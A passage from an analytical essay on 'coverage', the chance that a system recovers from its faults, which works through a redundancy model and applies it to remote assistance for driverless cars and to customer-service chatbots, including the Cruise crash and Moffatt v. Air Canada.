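Engineers who design fault-tolerant computers have long used "coverage" to mean something closer to the quality of the fallback. *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems* (Bouricius, Carter and Schneider, 1969) defined it as the probability that a system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model of a Repairable System* (Arnold, 1973) applied it to repairable systems.

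By this definition, System X has a coverage of zero, since nothing catches any of its 1,000 errors. System Y can't correctly answer 5,000 requests by itself, but it hands 4,900 of them to staff, who get 4,802 right, so its coverage is 96%. Y has five times as many faults as X but ends up with only 198 errors.

Even a very small gap in this kind of coverage can matter greatly. Suppose a system has two units, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails with probability p during a mission. The failures are independent. If one unit fails, the system has to detect the fault and continue on the other, which it does with probability c. The system therefore fails if both units fail, or if exactly one fails and the recovery doesn't work:

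probability of system failure = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − c)

If p is 0.001 and recovery is perfect (c = 1), the second term is zero and the system fails once in a million missions. If c is 0.99, the second term is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.01, or about 20 in a million, which brings the total to about 21 in a million. Lowering coverage from 100% to 99% therefore makes failure about 21 times as likely.

| Chance of recovering from a fault | System failures per million missions |
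|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 3 |
| 99% | 21 |
| 90% | 201 |
| 50% | 1,000 |

At 50% coverage, the two units together are exactly as likely to fail as one, and below that, adding the backup makes failure more likely. The table also shows that engineers starting from 99% should work on coverage, because raising it to 99.9% would cut the system's failures by a factor of seven, while halving each unit's failure probability would only roughly halve them.

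Two independent failures are very rare, but a failure of just one unit is about 2,000 times as common, and a faulty recovery is enough to make it serious. In that case the second unit works, but the system never switches to it, perhaps because the broken unit still produces plausible output. This is separate from the shared causes of failure that the beta-factor model describes.

### Remote helpers for driverless cars

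A robotaxi's main fallbacks are to stop somewhere safe and to ask a person for help. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that developers have tacitly accepted that they can't train a car for every rare situation, and that they use remote assistants to fill the gap. In Koopman's view, this can be safe if four conditions hold:

1. The car detects that it needs help.
2. The helper understands the scene, including what led up to it.
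3. The helper has enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
4. The helper's answer is right.

If each condition held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 96% of the time.

Koopman considers the first condition far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they weren't trained for. In San Francisco in October 2023, for example, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the woman 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The car was already moving when remote staff received a three-second video.

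Pulling over after a crash is normally a sensible fallback, but in this case it caused serious further injury, as Koopman points out in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*. A fallback is safe only if the system has assessed the situation accurately enough to choose it.

The crash also illustrates the second and third conditions, since helpers may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way transmission delay of only 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The wait for a free helper can be far longer when many cars need one at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

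Companies also limit what helpers can do. Aurora's helpers can only give advice, while Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Advice is safer if the connection fails, but it can't move a car whose software finds no acceptable path.

Companies play down the fourth condition. Aurora (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that its trucks would reject unsafe advice, and that a truck could pull off the freeway safely if nobody answered. Waymo says its cars can also reject suggestions. But a car that is safe without an answer may still be unsafe if it gets a wrong one. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 had stopped, and it drove on only after a helper gave it a wrong answer.

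*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances. It also criticizes Waymo for employing about half of its helpers in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The incident is poor evidence for the second criticism, because the NTSB found that the helper was in Michigan.

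The four conditions apply best to situations in which a car can stop and wait. Koopman goes further and attributes every driverless-car incident in the news to a failure of one of them, which is too broad. A remote helper couldn't have prevented a motorcycle from running into the back of a Waymo, and Waymo says its requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions.

### How often cars need help

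Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance, and all seven refused to give a figure. Without one, the public can't tell what share of driving the software handles alone.

Waymo replied that software improvements have reduced requests per mile, and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of them before a helper answers. It called the raw number immaterial to judging the software. May Mobility, another of the seven, wrote that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead.

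They have a point, since a car that asks for help too readily is safer than one that asks too rarely. But that is a reason to publish more detail rather than nothing, including how often an answer changed the car's plan, how long cars waited and how often the helper was wrong.

Waymo's staffing figures put a rough upper limit on how much human help its cars receive. In February 2026, it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the helpers were never idle, their 11,760 hours a week would come to less than 11 seconds per mile, or about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. The cars clearly aren't under constant human control, but this limit would still allow a ten-second session in every mile.

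Cruise was more open in 2023. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports that its cars were in a remote assistance session 2% to 4% of the time and each helper looked after 15 to 20 cars. Cruise could therefore have advertised cars that drove without assistance at least 96% of the time, while a passenger on a five-mile trip could expect about one session. Cruise added that its cars often opened a session before it was certain they would need help.

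Until April 2026, companies testing driverless cars in California had to report disengagements, meaning occasions when someone or something switched off the automation for safety reasons or because it had failed. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped the requirement because the reports mixed precautionary interventions with serious failures and gave no meaningful insight into safety.

Companies must now report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), each report must state how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether any of the company's other cars were stuck at the same time. The rule also applies to commercial services, which never had to report disengagements.

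These reports should provide much more information about what happens when the software can't handle a situation. They will still leave out many delays, because a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on after remote advice doesn't meet the definition. Most of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout ended with the car driving on by itself.

### Customer service without a person

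A customer-service program can also fail without anyone noticing. Fin's "assumed resolutions", in which the customer leaves without asking for more help, can include cases where the customer was satisfied with a wrong answer.

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada began with a wrong answer from the airline's website chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets and flew, but Air Canada refused the claim because its policy didn't allow requests after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

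When the conversation ended, Moffatt had a clear answer and no reason to ask for a person. The conversation would have counted as a success under any measure based on whether the customer asked for more help. The mistake was discovered only when Moffatt claimed the refund. Staff and a tribunal then had to settle a question that an employee could have answered in a minute.

A program's errors in conversations counted as resolved can outnumber the errors that staff make. Suppose a company counts 76% of 100,000 conversations as resolved by the program, and the program gives a wrong answer in 2% of those. Staff handle the rest and also make mistakes in 2%. The program then makes 1,520 mistakes and staff make 480. To find the program's mistakes, the company would have to check a random sample of resolved conversations and record how many customers came back about the same problem, by any channel.

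The resolution rate also overstates how much work the program saves if it mostly resolves easy cases. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations a day. Staff need four minutes for each of the 800 easy ones and 20 minutes for each of the 200 hard ones, or 7,200 minutes in total. A program then resolves 700 of the easy conversations and 60 of the hard ones:

| | Before the program | Left for staff |
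|---|---|---|
| Easy conversations | 800 | 100 |
| Hard conversations | 200 | 140 |
| Total staff time | 7,200 minutes | 3,200 minutes |
| Average time per conversation | 7.2 minutes | 13.3 minutes |

The program resolves 76% of conversations but saves only 56% of the work. If the company cut its staff by 76%, the remaining employees would have time for little more than half of the work that was left.

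Staff would also appear to get worse at their jobs. If they make mistakes in 1% of easy conversations and 6% of hard ones, their overall error rate rises from 2% to 3.9%, even though they handle each kind as well as before. System Y's total of 198 errors was based on staff getting 2% of the difficult requests wrong. If that 2% came from a time when they also handled the easy ones, and the true rate was 3.9%, Y would lead to about 290 errors, still far fewer than X's 1,000.
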